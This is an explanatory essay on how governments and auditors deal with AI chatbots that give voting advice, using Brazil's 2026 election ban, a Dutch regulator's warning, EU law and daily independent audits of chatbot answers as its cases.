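In the first round on 4 October, Flávio Bolsonaro unexpectedly came first with 47%, ahead of Lula with 45%, and the two advanced to a runoff on 25 October (Harrison and Leme, 2026, *Poll Tracker*). Chatbots had almost always named Bolsonaro second. His first-round win doesn't prove that their answers had no effect, since he might have done even better without them, but a large effect is hard to believe. To close the two-point gap, one voter in a hundred would have had to switch from Bolsonaro to Lula. If 5% of Brazilians had asked a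 chatbot for help in choosing, which is in line with the British and American surveys, one in five of them would have had to make that switch. Experiments with chatbots that actively campaigned found much smaller shifts than that in the United States, though the effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

### What the United States objected to

In August the American government accused Brazil of censoring the election, in a complaint about social media rather than the chatbot ban. X had stopped recommending posts by candidates to users who didn't follow them, and said it was complying with a TSE resolution (Saad, 2026, *Governo Trump acusa Brasil de censura após rede social alterar algoritmo*). A State Department official called the change censorship (Morales, 2026, *X Changes Brazil Election Algorithm, and the US Calls It Censorship*). The court had approved the rule in February 2024, two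 years before the chatbot ban (Diario de Pernambuco, 2026, *Atacada pelos EUA, regra do TSE evita privilégio de candidatos por algoritmos*).

The same objection could be made to the chatbot ban, and in one way it would be stronger, because the ban forbids companies to give voters advice they have asked for. X users who see fewer posts from candidates they don't follow haven't asked for those posts, and can still look them up. In the United States, such a law would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive political speech as well as to express it. Brazil's courts give more weight to equality between candidates, and have long accepted limits on broadcasters that American courts would not.

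Like defenders of the information-only rule, the ban's defenders can reply that voters can still get recommendations elsewhere. The ban also doesn't stop anyone from downloading an open model and running it on their own computer, where no company is providing the service. Few voters will do that, and those who do are unlikely to be those who most need help.

### Warnings instead of bans

The Dutch data protection authority chose a milder approach. About a week before the parliamentary election of October 2025, it publicly warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice, after its tests had shown that chatbots steered voters to a couple of parties. It also called on chatbot companies to prevent such use but didn't order them to.

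A warning leaves the decision to the voter and doesn't require a definition of ranking. It suits the Netherlands especially well because most Dutch voters already use voting advice applications. In a country where few people know of such tools, voters would learn what to avoid but not what to use instead. Experiments suggest that a short warning can halve a chatbot's influence on opinions, but participants read it immediately before the conversation. A press release a week before the election reaches fewer people, and probably not those who pay little attention to politics. To get closer to the experimental result, the company would have to show the warning in the chatbot whenever someone asks how to vote.

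### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act regulates some election tools without banning them. It classifies as high-risk any system intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, except tools that voters don't deal with directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep records, test its accuracy, allow for human oversight and enter it in a public database. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

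Whether the Act puts a chatbot under this heading depends on the purpose its maker states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A campaign's persuasion bot would plainly count. An app sold as an AI voting adviser might too, although its maker could argue that it only helps people find the party they already agree with. A general assistant whose makers say it isn't meant to influence votes probably wouldn't count, even if millions of people ask it whom to vote for. The test therefore works badly for the chatbots that voters use most. It could even put heavier duties on a small, careful adviser that publishes its method than on a popular chatbot that gives the same advice casually.

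Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to elections, pay for yearly independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users for ChatGPT's search function, well above the threshold. But the law was written for services that display other people's material, and it is less clear how it applies to an answer that a model composes from its training.

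### Independent audits and disclosure

Outsiders can audit chatbots without waiting for a new law. ITS Rio now collects chatbots' answers every day about the presidency and all the governors' races, and lets researchers, journalists and public bodies apply to use the archive. A daily record solves the main problem of the early rounds, when a dozen answers were too few to distinguish a change of policy from chance. It can also show the day a chatbot's behaviour changed.

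Meta AI's reversal after a model update in the middle of an election year illustrates why that matters. Nothing suggests that Meta meant to defy the court. A regulator could require companies to repeat their election tests before releasing a new model during a campaign, and to publish the results. This would cost little compared with training the model.

One weakness of the archive is that it collects answers through the companies' programming interfaces, and these answers can differ from what people see in the app. Anthropic made this argument when a nonprofit tested Claude before the American midterms. Companies could settle such disputes by giving auditors many ordinary consumer accounts. They could also disclose any political instructions in their system prompts and the sources their chatbots cite most often about each party.

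Disclosure alone will not help voters much, because hardly anyone reads disclosures. It helps journalists, rival parties and researchers, who can then publicize any problems. An audit also needs an agreed standard, as the Brazilian dispute shows. It would be better to report separately how often a chatbot names a single best candidate, whom it lists first and whom it leaves out. A company can fix each of these in a different way, and a single figure for "ranking" would not show which one is the problem.

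With audits of this kind, a country could also adopt a narrower ban than Brazil's. It could forbid a chatbot to promote a candidate it favours or one somebody has paid for, but allow advice that depends on the voter's stated values, gives its reasons and shows how close the runners-up were. Auditors can test for the difference by asking the same question with different values. If a voter who wants tougher sentencing and one who wants shorter sentences get the same recommendation even though the candidates disagree on sentencing, the chatbot isn't basing it on what they said they wanted. A regulator could run this test thousands of times before the campaign begins and find bias that no user could discover from her own conversation.
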